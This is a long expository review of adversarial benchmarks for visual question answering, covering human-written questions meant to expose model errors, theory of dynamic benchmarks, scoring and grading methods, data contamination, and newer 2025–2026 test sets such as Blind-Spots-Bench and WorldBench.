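This also creates a bad incentive, because a research team can top the ranking with a model that is, in Bowman and Dahl's words, "different without being better". The test has no questions that would expose the model's new errors. A team could do this on purpose, for instance by not training on the data used to train the model in the loop.

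"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" argues that a good test covers the whole task, has reliable answers, is large or hard enough to detect improvements, and does not reward models with harmful social biases. Keeping questions because a model failed them helps mainly by making the test harder. This is useful because a few thousand questions are typically enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. However, hard questions don't have to come from one model's failures.

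*Dynabench* has people question current models over many rounds, so later writers can discover whether a new model has lost an old skill. This protection lasts only while the rounds continue, so a fixed collection such as AdVQA doesn't have it.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested the worry about narrowness. Its lead author, Eric Wallace, had also led the Quizbowl study, and three of the Dynabench researchers took part. Over 20 rounds of natural language inference, statements written to fool a model had more varied words and sentence structures than ordinary ones, and fewer patterns that gave away the label. This is good evidence that writers don't always settle into a narrow set of tricks, but weaker evidence about coverage, since varied wording doesn't guarantee that the statements test every skill the task needs.

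The simplest remedy is to report scores on an ordinary test as well, as the AdVQA and AVQA papers both do with VQA v2. That test would immediately expose the new model in the example. Bowman and Dahl propose something similar, with frequent ordinary tests and occasional competitions in which people try to fool several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one was to fool.

### How far repeated rounds can go

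Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether models would keep improving if the rounds continued indefinitely. In each round of their simplified process, researchers train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε above the best possible. Writers then find all the errors the model makes across the whole task, and the researchers mix these errors with the earlier data for the next round. The final answer to any question is the majority vote of all the models so far.

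If training is perfect (ε = 0), three rounds are enough. Each model answers every question in its training data correctly, including all those the earlier models got wrong. At most one of the three can therefore be wrong about any question, so the majority answer is always right.

With imperfect training, three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε², as long as the initial data resemble the task as a whole. If ε is 0.1, the bound is 0.01 times a constant factor. More rounds may not help, since Shirali and colleagues prove that on some tasks the majority's error can stay at ε²/8 or higher however many rounds there are. Later models can forget what earlier ones learned.

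This is a worst case, so some projects may not stall after three rounds. But when Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on small photographs and on inference questions, the error levelled off above zero in both, even though they had set up each task so that a perfect model existed. They also describe a scheme that repeats the three-round process three times and combines the results. It guarantees an error of the order of ε³ but requires nine rounds of writing. These results don't explain why retraining achieved little from the start on AVQA.

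### Questions that are hard for people too

Wrong or arbitrary reference answers make the problem worse. No model can learn an arbitrary answer, so questions with such answers keep turning up among the errors. Shirali and colleagues prove that if these questions make up a share of the task larger than ε, they soon become a substantial part of the collected data.

Phang and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Five people had labelled each question in the MNLI test, and on average 88.5% of them agreed with the final label. Among the questions left after the strongest filter, agreement was 73.2%. It couldn't have been below 60%, because MNLI's makers had kept only questions on which at least three of the five agreed. The remaining questions might be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and a low score on them doesn't show which.

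AdVQA's checks seem to have prevented most of this, since people agreed more on its answers than on those in VQA v2. It is less certain that AVQA avoided it, because people scored 78.2% on its questions.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure, AdvScore, that is high only when questions are harder for models than for people. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of whoever answers and the difficulty of each question together. The chance of a right answer is

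σ(γ(β − θ))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The remaining term, γ, is how strongly the answer depends on skill. For an ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, γ is close to zero, because skilled people do little better than unskilled ones.

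The score of a question is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here μ is the chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the group's average. δ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, and it lowers the score of doubtful questions. κ measures how well the question separates strong from weak answerers. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

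Suppose a person has a skill of 1, a model has a skill of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 0.5. If γ is 1, the person has a 62% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 38% chance, so μ is 0.24. If γ is 0.1, the chances are 51% and 49%, and μ falls to about 0.02.

Sung and colleagues compared four text datasets using answers from people and from ten language models. One of the datasets is their own, AdvQA, which contains no images even though its name ends in "vQA".

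| Text dataset | μ | κ | δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (Sung and colleagues) | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Quizbowl questions written to fool a machine | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2, statements to fact-check | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, questions with two steps | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

The Quizbowl questions had the highest score when Sung and colleagues included only models from 2020, but their score fell sharply as newer models were added. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. A dataset can therefore still be known as hard after models have started to do better on it than people.

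AdvScore ranked its creators' own dataset first, but this is less impressive because expert editors had filtered the dataset's questions, and players had flagged more bad ones, before the final comparison. The measure is also expensive because it needs many answers from people whose skill can be estimated. And it can't restore coverage, so a dataset could have a high AdvScore and still test only a small part of the task.

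### Whether the failures make good training data

The evidence on training comes mostly from text, and the two most careful studies seem to disagree. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had 741 crowdworkers write questions about the same pool of Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned each person to try to fool the model BERT, to try to fool the model ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions with no model present.

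For each of the two models, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of equal size. The first contained questions that had fooled the model, the second contained questions picked at random from all those the same writers wrote, whether or not the questions had fooled it, and the third contained ordinary questions.

Training on questions that had fooled a model helped with other adversarial questions. On the *Beat the AI* questions written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six the advantage was more than ten points. Training on adversarial questions did often help on DROP, but people had also written DROP's questions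 to fool a model.

The random questions usually made better training data than the ones from the same writers that fooled the model, so discarding questions a model answers correctly tends to make the data worse. One possible reason is that some kinds of question become scarce. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random questions from people trying to fool BERT and 50 of those that did fool it. The writers avoided such questions, probably because BERT was good at them, and keeping only the questions that fooled it then roughly halved their number. Writers' choices and selection may also explain why AdVQA has many counting questions.

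Wallace and colleagues got a more favourable result. They had workers write statements about ten paragraphs over 20 rounds, using three methods: no model, a model that stayed the same, and a model retrained after every round. Workers wrote 550 statements per round for each method. Wallace and colleagues then tested the resulting models on about 980 statements that researchers had written about the same paragraphs without using a model.

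After four rounds, training on the ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. After 20 rounds, the most accurate model was the one trained on statements written against the retrained model, which made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Training on statements written against the unchanged model gave the second-best result.

Wallace and colleagues expected more rounds of retraining to overcome the problem that Kaushik and colleagues found in a single round, and this fits the fact that ordinary statements did better early on. But retraining can't be the whole reason, because statements written against the unchanged model also did better than ordinary ones in the end. Another likely reason is how much people wrote about each text. Wallace and colleagues had around 700 usable statements per paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three questions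 per passage. Ordinary writers probably repeat themselves after hundreds of statements about one paragraph, whereas people trying to fool a model have a reason to look for something new.

The two studies also used different tests. Kaushik and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar material from other datasets, while Wallace and colleagues used the paragraphs on which the models had trained. The two results are therefore compatible. Writing questions to fool a model can help people cover a small set of texts thoroughly, but training on a few failures from each of many texts can make the model worse on other material. AVQA was closer to the second case, with a handful of questions for each of thousands of images and small gains from retraining.

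### What else decides how often people fool a model

The validated error rate avoids much of the selection effect because it counts the questions a model gets right as well as those it gets wrong. But it still depends on several things besides the model, including the writers' skill. Wallace and colleagues left one model unchanged for 20 rounds, yet the rate varied between rounds because different workers had different success rates. In early trials, Sung and colleagues found that crowdworkers often wrote ambiguous or badly formed questions, so they recruited experienced trivia writers instead.

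Pay affects which questions people try. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers 75 cents for five questions and another 15 cents for each one that fooled the model, so a worker could double their pay by fooling it every time. This gives workers a reason to find one kind of question that works and keep asking it. A flat fee gives them less reason to look for errors.

More time with the model can make people better at fooling it. Wallace and colleagues found that asking each worker for ten statements about the same paragraph helped workers understand the model's behaviour and write harder statements. AdVQA's writers had twice as many tries per image as AVQA's, and their photographs were more like those the model was trained on. So the similar error rates, about 38% for AdVQA's first version and 35% for AVQA's first round, don't show that the models were equally easy to fool.

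Kaushik and colleagues' random assignment allows a fairer comparison. On ordinary questions, ELECTRA got 74.2% of answers exactly right and BERT got 73.1%. Yet the final datasets contain about 17,500 questions that fooled ELECTRA and 13,600 that fooled BERT, out of roughly 50,000 that each group wrote. By this measure, ELECTRA was easier to fool. However, other people checked only about a fifth of the questions, so some of the apparent errors may have been the writers' own.

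## From 2022 to 2025: old questions for new models, and new questions against them

After 2021, researchers tested newer models on AdVQA's questions, mostly in studies of other topics, such as training methods or whether models can decline to answer when they should.

*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) mixed AdVQA questions with ordinary ones and reported accuracy only for the mixtures. The model OFA-Large scored 77.79% on VQA v2 and 62.93% on a mixture that was half AdVQA, so it must have scored about 2 × 62.93 − 77.79 = 48% on AdVQA alone. Similar calculations for the paper's other mixtures give 47% to 48%.

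In *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained two vision-language models, PaliGemma-3B and LLaVA-7B, on VQA v2 and then tested them. The table shows these results alongside two from 2021.

| Model | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| MoViE+MCAN, trained again | 69.8 | 30.0 |
| M4C | 67.7 | 36.6 |
| CLIP-ViL | 70.7 | about 37 |
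| OFA-Base | 75.2 | about 44 |
| OFA-Large | 77.8 | about 48 |
| LLaVA-7B, using a tenth of VQA v2 | 72.5 | 40.2 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 86.3 | 49.8 |
| Human agreement | 80.8 | 89.0 |

The 2021 scores and the human score on AdVQA are for its test questions, and the others are for its validation questions, so differences of a few points mean little. CLIP-ViL combines the same two designs as the model that AdVQA's question writers tried to fool, but has a better component for processing images, which may explain most of its lead over the retrained MoViE+MCAN.

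PaliGemma scored more than five points above the human figure on VQA v2 but 39 points below people on AdVQA. It appeared four years after the model in the loop and has a different design, so the selection effect should lower its score much less. The questions were probably difficult for VQA models in general. But PaliGemma is a small model from 2024, and its score is weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would do.

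### Training methods meant to preserve robustness

Training a general model for one task can damage what it learned before. Huang and colleagues designed their method, DiGraP, to limit this damage. At each training step, the method compares two directions of change: one that reduces errors on the new task, and one that returns the model's weights towards their original values. If **g**<sub>1</sub> and **g**<sub>2</sub> are the gradients for these two goals, and they conflict, DiGraP replaces **g**<sub>1</sub> with

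**g**<sub>1</sub> − ω (**g**<sub>1</sub> · **g**<sub>2</sub> / ‖**g**<sub>2</sub>‖²) **g**<sub>2</sub>

Setting ω to 1 removes the whole part of the update that moves the weights away from their starting point, while setting it to 0 leaves training unchanged. Each layer has its own ω, which changes during training and starts at 0 so that the model can first adapt to the task.

Ordinary training on VQA v2 raised PaliGemma's AdVQA score from 30.5% to 49.8%, and training with DiGraP instead brought it to 51.4%. DiGraP also raised LLaVA's score from 40.2% to 43.1%. Two rival methods brought PaliGemma to about 51%, while three others reached only 43% to 46%, worse than ordinary training. None of the methods came close to human accuracy.

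### Familiar questions with unfamiliar answers

One might expect a model to fail on AdVQA because the questions look unlike those in its training data. Huang and colleagues measured how far each test set lies from VQA v2's training questions. They ran every example through the trained PaliGemma and averaged the model's internal features into a single list of numbers, **z**. They then calculated the Mahalanobis distance:

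S = √((**z** − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (**z** − μ))

Here μ is the average of **z** over the training examples, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. The formula measures each difference from the average relative to the usual variation. If one feature typically varies by 10 and an unrelated one by 1, an example 5 away from the average on the first feature has a distance of 0.5, while an example 5 away on the second has a distance of 5.

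The table shows average distances for the question alone and for the image and question together, as well as PaliGemma's accuracy before and after ordinary training. VQA-CE contains VQA v2 questions for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. TextVQA requires reading text in images, VizWiz uses photographs and questions from blind people, and OK-VQA requires outside knowledge.

| Test set | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Question distance | Joint distance |
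|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 54.4 | 86.3 | 38.7 | 34.8 |
| IV-VQA | 64.0 | 94.4 | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| CV-VQA | 44.7 | 69.4 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | 50.1 | 78.9 | 40.8 | 35.3 |
| VQA-CP | 54.3 | 86.2 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| VQA-CE | 30.7 | 71.7 | 40.2 | 37.1 |
| AdVQA | 30.5 | 49.8 | 40.7 | 35.0 |
| TextVQA | 14.9 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 45.7 |
| VizWiz | 16.8 | 22.9 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| OK-VQA | 28.6 | 48.3 | 48.2 | 40.9 |

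(The paper's text describes higher values as closer, but the values themselves make sense only if higher means farther.)

AdVQA is almost exactly as close to the training data as VQA v2's validation questions, yet PaliGemma's accuracy on it is 36 points lower. Its accuracy is about the same on OK-VQA, which is much farther from the training data. VQA-Rephrasings has nearly the same question distance as AdVQA, but the model's accuracy drops only seven points on it. Unfamiliar wording therefore can't be the main reason for the low AdVQA score.

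This makes sense because the people writing the questions used the same collection of photographs as VQA v2 and, like the earlier workers, often asked for a count or a colour. "How many fingers" looks much like "how many people" but may be harder to answer. The distance measures resemblance, and a question can resemble thousands of others while asking about a detail the model can't make out. The measure also relies on PaliGemma's features, so it could miss differences that those features don't capture.

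*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison and found that, across all ten sets, accuracy tended to be lower where joint distance was greater (a correlation of −0.78 after ordinary training). AdVQA is a clear exception. The two papers come from the same group and share the same baseline results, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

*FRAMES-VQA* also looked at what made individual examples unusual. Among those with a large joint distance, 46% had an unusual question about an ordinary image, 10% had an ordinary question about an unusual image, and 15% were unusual in both ways. The unusual questions included "What is the name of the knot used on this tie?" and one about the sum of the numbers on two jerseys.

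VQA-CP lost its original purpose when it was used to test PaliGemma. The model trained on VQA v2 instead of VQA-CP's reshuffled training set, so answer frequencies no longer differed between training and testing, and it scored nearly the same on VQA-CP as on VQA v2. It may also have trained on some of VQA-CP's test questions.

### Whether a model knows when to decline

A system for blind users should sometimes decline to answer. Dancette and colleagues measured how well models do this by their coverage at 1% risk, the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate at or below 1%. To choose which questions the model should answer, they trained a separate component, the selector, to estimate whether each answer was right. They trained ten copies of the VQA model, each on nine tenths of the data, and had each copy answer the remaining tenth. The selector then learned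 from these answers which questions models tend to get wrong.

On VQA v2 alone, OFA-Large with its selector could answer 32.9% of the questions at 1% risk. Coverage fell to 25.4% when a tenth of the questions came from AdVQA, and to 3.5% when half did. The model's accuracy on the half-and-half mixture was still 63%, so a selector that recognised every correct answer could have let it answer well over half of the questions. With OFA-Large's own confidence in place of the selector, coverage on that mixture was only 0.12%.

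Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the low coverage with AdVQA. OFA-Base was less accurate on a mixture of VQA v2 and VizWiz (48%) than on one of VQA v2 and AdVQA (60%), but its coverage was higher with VizWiz (11.8%) than with AdVQA (4.0%). Dancette and colleagues point out that VizWiz questions and photographs are easier to distinguish from those in VQA v2. This supports the results on distance. AdVQA questions are difficult for a model to answer, and it also has difficulty detecting that they are hard.

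Checking a model's answers by rewording the questions did not help on AdVQA. *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024) tested whether a model's answer is more reliable if it stays the same when the question changes slightly. A second model receives the image and the first model's answer, then writes new questions that should have that answer. The first model then answers these questions. The model BLIP could answer 25% of OK-VQA questions while getting at most 20% of those answers wrong. Among questions where its answer stayed the same across all five rewordings, the share rose to 44%. On AdVQA, it was 1% in both cases.

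With 30% errors allowed, BLIP's coverage of AdVQA fell from 9% to 4% when it had to answer consistently five times. A model that misreads a clock can misread it the same way however the question is worded. The method is also flawed because the second model sometimes changes a question's meaning when rephrasing it.

### When a correct answer gets no credit

Chat-style models write freely instead of choosing from a fixed list, so even correct answers often fail the exact match that the standard VQA formula requires. Before training on VQA v2, LLaVA-7B scored 3.3% on that dataset and 1.2% on AdVQA, lower than a model would score by answering "no" to every question. LLaVA was probably giving many reasonable answers in the wrong form, since training on a tenth of VQA v2 raised its scores to 72.5% and 40.2%.

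Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, measured how often the formula scores answers wrongly. They collected 22,100 answers from four models on three datasets and had five people judge each one. In 16.33% of cases, at least four of the five considered the answer right but the formula gave it less than half credit. The opposite error, a high score for an answer that people rejected, occurred in 1.72% of cases.

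For example, one question asked what was ironic about a photograph. The annotators wrote answers such as "boat on land", and a model received no credit for "there is a boat on the street". Mañas and colleagues examined 400 such cases and assigned each to one or more categories. In 34% the question had several good answers, in 28% the model gave more or less detail than the annotators, and in 21% it used a synonym. In 8% the people judging the answer had made a mistake.

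Their alternative, LAVE, uses a language model as the grader. The grader receives eight worked examples, the question, the annotators' answers and the model's answer, but not the image. Adding a description of the image made almost no difference overall. The grader explains its judgment and gives a rating r of 1, 2 or 3, which becomes a score of (r − 1) / 2, so a partly correct answer can earn 0.5.

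Mañas and colleagues used rank correlation to compare both methods with people's judgments, where 100 means the same order and 0 means no relation. LAVE with GPT-3.5 reached 68.9, and the standard formula reached 60.1. The difference was largest for free-form answers to questions with only one reference answer. On BLIP-2's answers to one such dataset, the correlation was 60.2 for LAVE and 41.2 for the standard formula.

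The improvement was much smaller for a model whose answers were more often wrong, because a grader can accept answers it should reject. When asked what a certain kind of sink is called, a model answered "sink", and GPT-3.5 accepted it. This matters for AdVQA, where even the better models in the table fail about half the questions. Mañas and colleagues did not test their method on AdVQA. Exact matching may also do less harm on AdVQA than on other datasets, at least for models that give short answers, because 59% of its test questions ask for a number or a yes or no.

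Other researchers have used LAVE with newer graders. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) applied it with Llama-3.3-70B because each question had only one reference answer. Scores from different graders are not directly comparable, since one may accept an answer that another rejects.

### Old answers in new training data

A second problem, which even perfect grading would not solve, is that models may have been trained on the test material. Most later scores use AdVQA's validation questions, which have been public with their answers since 2021, so any training data gathered after that could include them. The photographs have been public for longer and occur in many other datasets, so a model may have learned a good deal about a picture before being tested on it.

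A result in *FRAMES-VQA* shows why high scores on VQA v2 need checking. Full training of PaliGemma on a tenth of VQA v2 gave 95.8% accuracy on a sample of the validation questions. People disagree on some answers, so even a program that always gave the most popular one could not score much higher. PaliGemma is unlikely to have predicted people's answers that well from the pictures alone. It may have learned the validation answers earlier, or the scoring may have contained an error. Its average on the six test sets closest to VQA v2, including AdVQA, was 60.7%.

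A low score on AdVQA is therefore easier to interpret than a high one, provided that the grading is fair. To interpret a high score, researchers would need to test the model on new photographs and questions of the same kinds. If it did much worse on those, it had probably learned the old answers. Even if the model had never seen AdVQA, a high score would show only that it could answer questions that fooled a model in 2021, which were not written to find the newer model's weaknesses.

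### New tests for chat-style models

From 2023, researchers wrote new questions for vision-language models. They often called the results "adversarial" or "challenging", words that cover three different ways of collecting questions:

- **Live human attack.** A model answers while people write, as in AdVQA and AVQA.
- **Filtering after writing.** People write the questions first, and the makers of the test then remove those that models answer correctly. Writers don't need any feedback from a model, but the selection effect still lowers the scores of the models used as filters.
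- **Expert design without a model.** Specialists write questions about weaknesses they already suspect, and keep them whether or not a model fails. This avoids the selection effect but can miss weaknesses that nobody suspected.

HallusionBench (2023) belongs to the last group. Experts wrote 1,129 questions about 346 images, many of them charts, maps and optical illusions. They had edited some of the images, and by comparing a model's answers for the original and edited versions, they could tell whether it was using the picture or relying on prior knowledge. At the benchmark's launch, GPT-4V answered every question correctly in 31.4% of the matched sets, and every other model scored below 16%.

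In October 2026, *RECAP* (2026) still used HallusionBench to compare training methods for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A language model reworded each question five times, and people checked a fifth of the rewordings and rejected 8% of those. If the rest were flawed at the same rate, about 6% of all the rewordings changed the answer or were ambiguous but went unchecked. A version of Qwen trained with a common method scored between 52% and 59% on images with strong distortions. These scores measure accuracy on single questions, so they can't be compared with GPT-4V's 31.4%.

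HaloQuest (2024) has about 7,700 questions about real and computer-generated images. Some rest on a false premise, such as a question about the colour of a hat that isn't there, and others ask for information the image doesn't give. People and a language model wrote the questions, and the makers used other models' answers to find those that were too easy, so the dataset relies mainly on filtering questions after they are written. All the open models tested at launch scored below 36%.

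Telling a model that it may decline to answer such questions helps only partly. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* tested this with questions that could not be answered from the video. Most models still got no more than half of them right. Two improved greatly, but they also began to answer "Not enough information" when the video did contain the answer.

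Vibe-Eval (2024), from the company Reka, has 269 prompts with answers written by experts. The 100 hard prompts are ones that Reka's own model, Reka Core, could not solve, so its score on them is low by design. This selection makes the hard prompts the part of the test closest to a live attack. Every leading model tested at launch failed more than half of them. Reka Core was also the automatic grader, even for the hard prompts it had failed, though it had the experts' answers for reference.

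NaturalBench (2024) doesn't fit neatly into any of the three groups. Its makers looked for pairs of photographs and captions that older models mixed up. A language model then wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs, and people checked the results. VQA v2 pairs photographs in the same way. The makers used models' failures to choose the photographs, but nobody wrote the questions to fool a particular model. At launch, people scored above 90%, and even GPT-4o was at least 50 points behind.

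ZeroBench (2025) is the most extreme case of filtering questions after they are written. People wrote difficult questions that took several steps, and the makers removed those that leading models could answer. All 20 models in the first comparison scored zero on the 100 questions that remained. This shows that people could still write questions that defeated these models in early 2025, but a comparison in which every model scores zero can't identify the best one. With only 100 questions, the first small differences between later models could easily be due to luck.

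All these launch scores describe models from 2023 to early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

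## Students and researchers against the models of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, each student in a graduate AI course at EPFL in Lausanne had to find five questions that looked easy for people but that the leading chatbots got wrong. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Blind-Spots-Bench*, turned the roughly 287 questions into a public test of 235. They removed duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily. For each remaining question, they wrote down the expected answer, the conditions an answer had to meet and the mistakes models typically made.

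Only 43 of the questions, about 18%, include a picture and require an answer in words. The rest are text only or require the model to draw something. One picture is a word-search puzzle with ten marked words, and an answer that misses one or adds another counts as wrong. Another shows points joined by numbered arrows, and the model must find the shortest route from A to B. Models often follow an arrow in the wrong direction or use a connection that doesn't exist.

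### What 43 questions can show

Each model answered every question four times, without tools. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers against the written solutions. In a check of 88 text answers, its grades matched people's on 85. The table shows average accuracy in percent for some of the models, with standard errors.

| Model | 43 questions with pictures | 21 counting questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.9 ± 6.4 | 57.1 |
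| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.5 ± 6.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.7 ± 6.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1 ± 6.7 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (best open model) | 48.8 ± 6.9 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5 | 37.8 ± 6.7 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.0 ± 6.8 | 29.8 |

The scores are imprecise because there are so few questions. A 95% interval is about 54% to 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 46% to 71% for GPT-5.5. The two scores differ by three or four questions, which is weak evidence that Gemini is better with pictures.

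No model reached 60% on counting. Of the 21 counting questions, one is text-only and the other 20 make up almost half of the picture questions, so a model's score on the picture part depends heavily on how well it counts. As with AdVQA, the writers' choices may partly explain why so many questions involve counting. Students may have tried it first because they had heard that chatbots were bad at it.

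Newer models did much better than those of late 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.5 scored 21 points above GPT-5. Santelmo and colleagues conclude that the latest models are significantly more robust. But they say the students mainly tried to fool two frontier models, which the paper does not name. If those were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the questions were selected for being hard for the older models, which lowered their scores and exaggerated the improvement.

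The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba offer a cleaner comparison, since they were probably not among the two targets. Qwen3-VL-30B, from September 2025, scored 25.0%, and Qwen3.5-35B, a model of similar size from March 2026, scored 47.1%, which suggests that much of the improvement is probably real. Kimi K2.6, however, scored 41.9%, about the same as its predecessor.

Some of the original failures may have been due to chance or weaker settings. GPT-5 correctly answered 70.6% of the text questions, although the students were supposed to submit questions that frontier models failed. It ran with its reasoning mode on in the test, but the chatbots the students used may not have. It answered 51.2% of the picture questions correctly at least once in four tries.

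Santelmo and colleagues checked by hand that the questions were clear and not too hard, but they did not measure how often people answer them correctly, which they name as a limitation. Blind-Spots-Bench therefore has no human score to compare with AdVQA's 89%. If people scored 90% on the pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be far behind, but if careless counting lowered their score to 75%, the gap would be small.

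### Choosing the pictures first

In *WorldBench*, a larger collection from June 2026, Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the variety of the images limits which questions people can ask, and so which weaknesses they can find. The earlier collections were limited to the images in their source datasets. AdVQA used everyday COCO photographs, which rarely prompt questions about charts or websites. In AVQA, the share of questions about reading rose and fell with the amount of writing in each round's images.

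Yin and colleagues first drew up a list of 2,000 visual concepts in seven domains. A language model proposed subdomains, people removed or merged the redundant ones, and the model broke the rest into concepts such as "crab", "comedy show" and "supply and demand curve". For most concepts, the researchers searched the web, looked through a few hundred pictures and chose one. They preferred busy scenes to close-ups of a single object. They took pictures from a robot's point of view from an existing dataset because these were hard to find online.

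To check that the pictures were varied, the researchers sampled 1,000 from each of several benchmarks, including VQA v2, and used a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers. They then calculated the effective rank of each sample:

exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>)

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the variation that lies along direction i. If the pictures vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the variation and three others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

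WorldBench usually came first or second on this measure and a similar one. The rankings of the other benchmarks varied between networks, and each network tended to score pictures like those in its own training data as more varied. A simpler test supports WorldBench's high ranking. Twelve volunteers made 360 comparisons between panels of 100 pictures from two benchmarks, and they rated WorldBench the most varied overall.

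This makes the collection less arbitrary, but writers still decided what to ask, and a question about a picture of a crab need not be about the crab. Even when it is, one picture is little evidence of how well a model handles crabs. The list also gives every concept one picture, regardless of how often people would ask about it in practice.

### Revising a question until a model fails

For each picture, a writer drafted a question with four possible answers and tried it on several models. If they all answered correctly, the writer revised the question until at least one failed. Yin and colleagues wanted natural questions, unlike those in ZeroBench, which often chain several tasks together. As new models came out during the work, the researchers changed the panel:

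| Questions | Models on the panel |
|---|---|
| 321 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-Plus |
| 352 | the same three and Seed1.6-Vision |
| 779 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Seed1.6-Vision |
| 542 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus, Kimi K2.5 |

(The published counts add up to 1,994, six short of the stated 2,000.)

This rule is much milder than AdVQA's, since a WorldBench question could stay even if three of the four models answered it correctly. It still limited the models' average accuracy to 75% when the questions were written, because at least one model had to fail each question.

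Four of the 15 models in the final comparison, including the winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also on the last panel. That panel influenced only a quarter of the questions, so the penalty is limited. If the rule lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on those 542 questions by ten points, its overall score would fall by less than three. But models related to a panel member can lose points too, as Li found for text models, and every panel included a GPT, a Gemini and a Qwen, while none included Claude or Grok. Gemini's true lead over Claude and Grok may therefore be slightly larger than the measured one.

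The changing panel also makes the questions uneven in difficulty. A question that had to fool only GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Qwen3-VL-Plus may be easy for a 2026 model. Separate scores for the four groups of questions would show any such difference, but Yin and colleagues report only totals and results by domain.

The researchers reviewed every question several times to catch bad ones, and had outside volunteers audit 100. They turned the problems the volunteers found into general rules and used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to apply them to the whole set. They do not say how many of the 100 had problems, and they did not have people take the test.

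One question offers four descriptions of a page headed "Fundamentals Glossary": a document open in an editor, a PDF, a scan and a webpage. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, classed three of them as plausible. Perhaps most people could immediately tell which description is correct, but only a human score would show whether they can.

### Where the models did well and badly

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.0%, and Qwen3.5-VL-27B, the best open model, scored 56.6%. Gemma-4-E4B scored 34.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. The table shows accuracy by domain for five of the models. "Agents" covers pictures from robots, games and tasks on websites.

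| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-VL-Plus (thinking) | GPT-5.4 (high) | Qwen3.5-VL-27B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living things | 62.0 | 56.3 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 46.1 |
| Objects | 60.7 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 57.5 | 52.8 |
| Scenes | 61.4 | 55.0 | 54.3 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
| Digital world | 71.4 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 59.3 |
| Academics | 64.0 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| Documents, charts and tables | 73.8 | 60.2 | 64.5 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
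| Agents | 62.0 | 63.3 | 63.9 | 60.2 | 56.0 |
| All questions | 64.0 | 59.3 | 58.2 | 56.6 | 53.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about ten points higher on screens and documents than on animals, objects and scenes, the traditional subjects of VQA. All five models did worse on living things than on documents. Writers kept revising questions in every domain until a model failed, so these gaps don't necessarily show that animals are harder for models in general. The writers may have found it easier to write a very hard question about a photograph than about a table.

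According to Yin and colleagues, the models often struggled with fine detail, including counting, and drew conclusions without looking closely. In one response they published, Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked which colour of hat most people in a picture were wearing. It chose black after describing only two people in black hats, although it had also mentioned some straw-coloured ones. In another, GLM-4.6V copied out song lyrics in capital letters and then concluded that only the first letter of each sentence was a capital.

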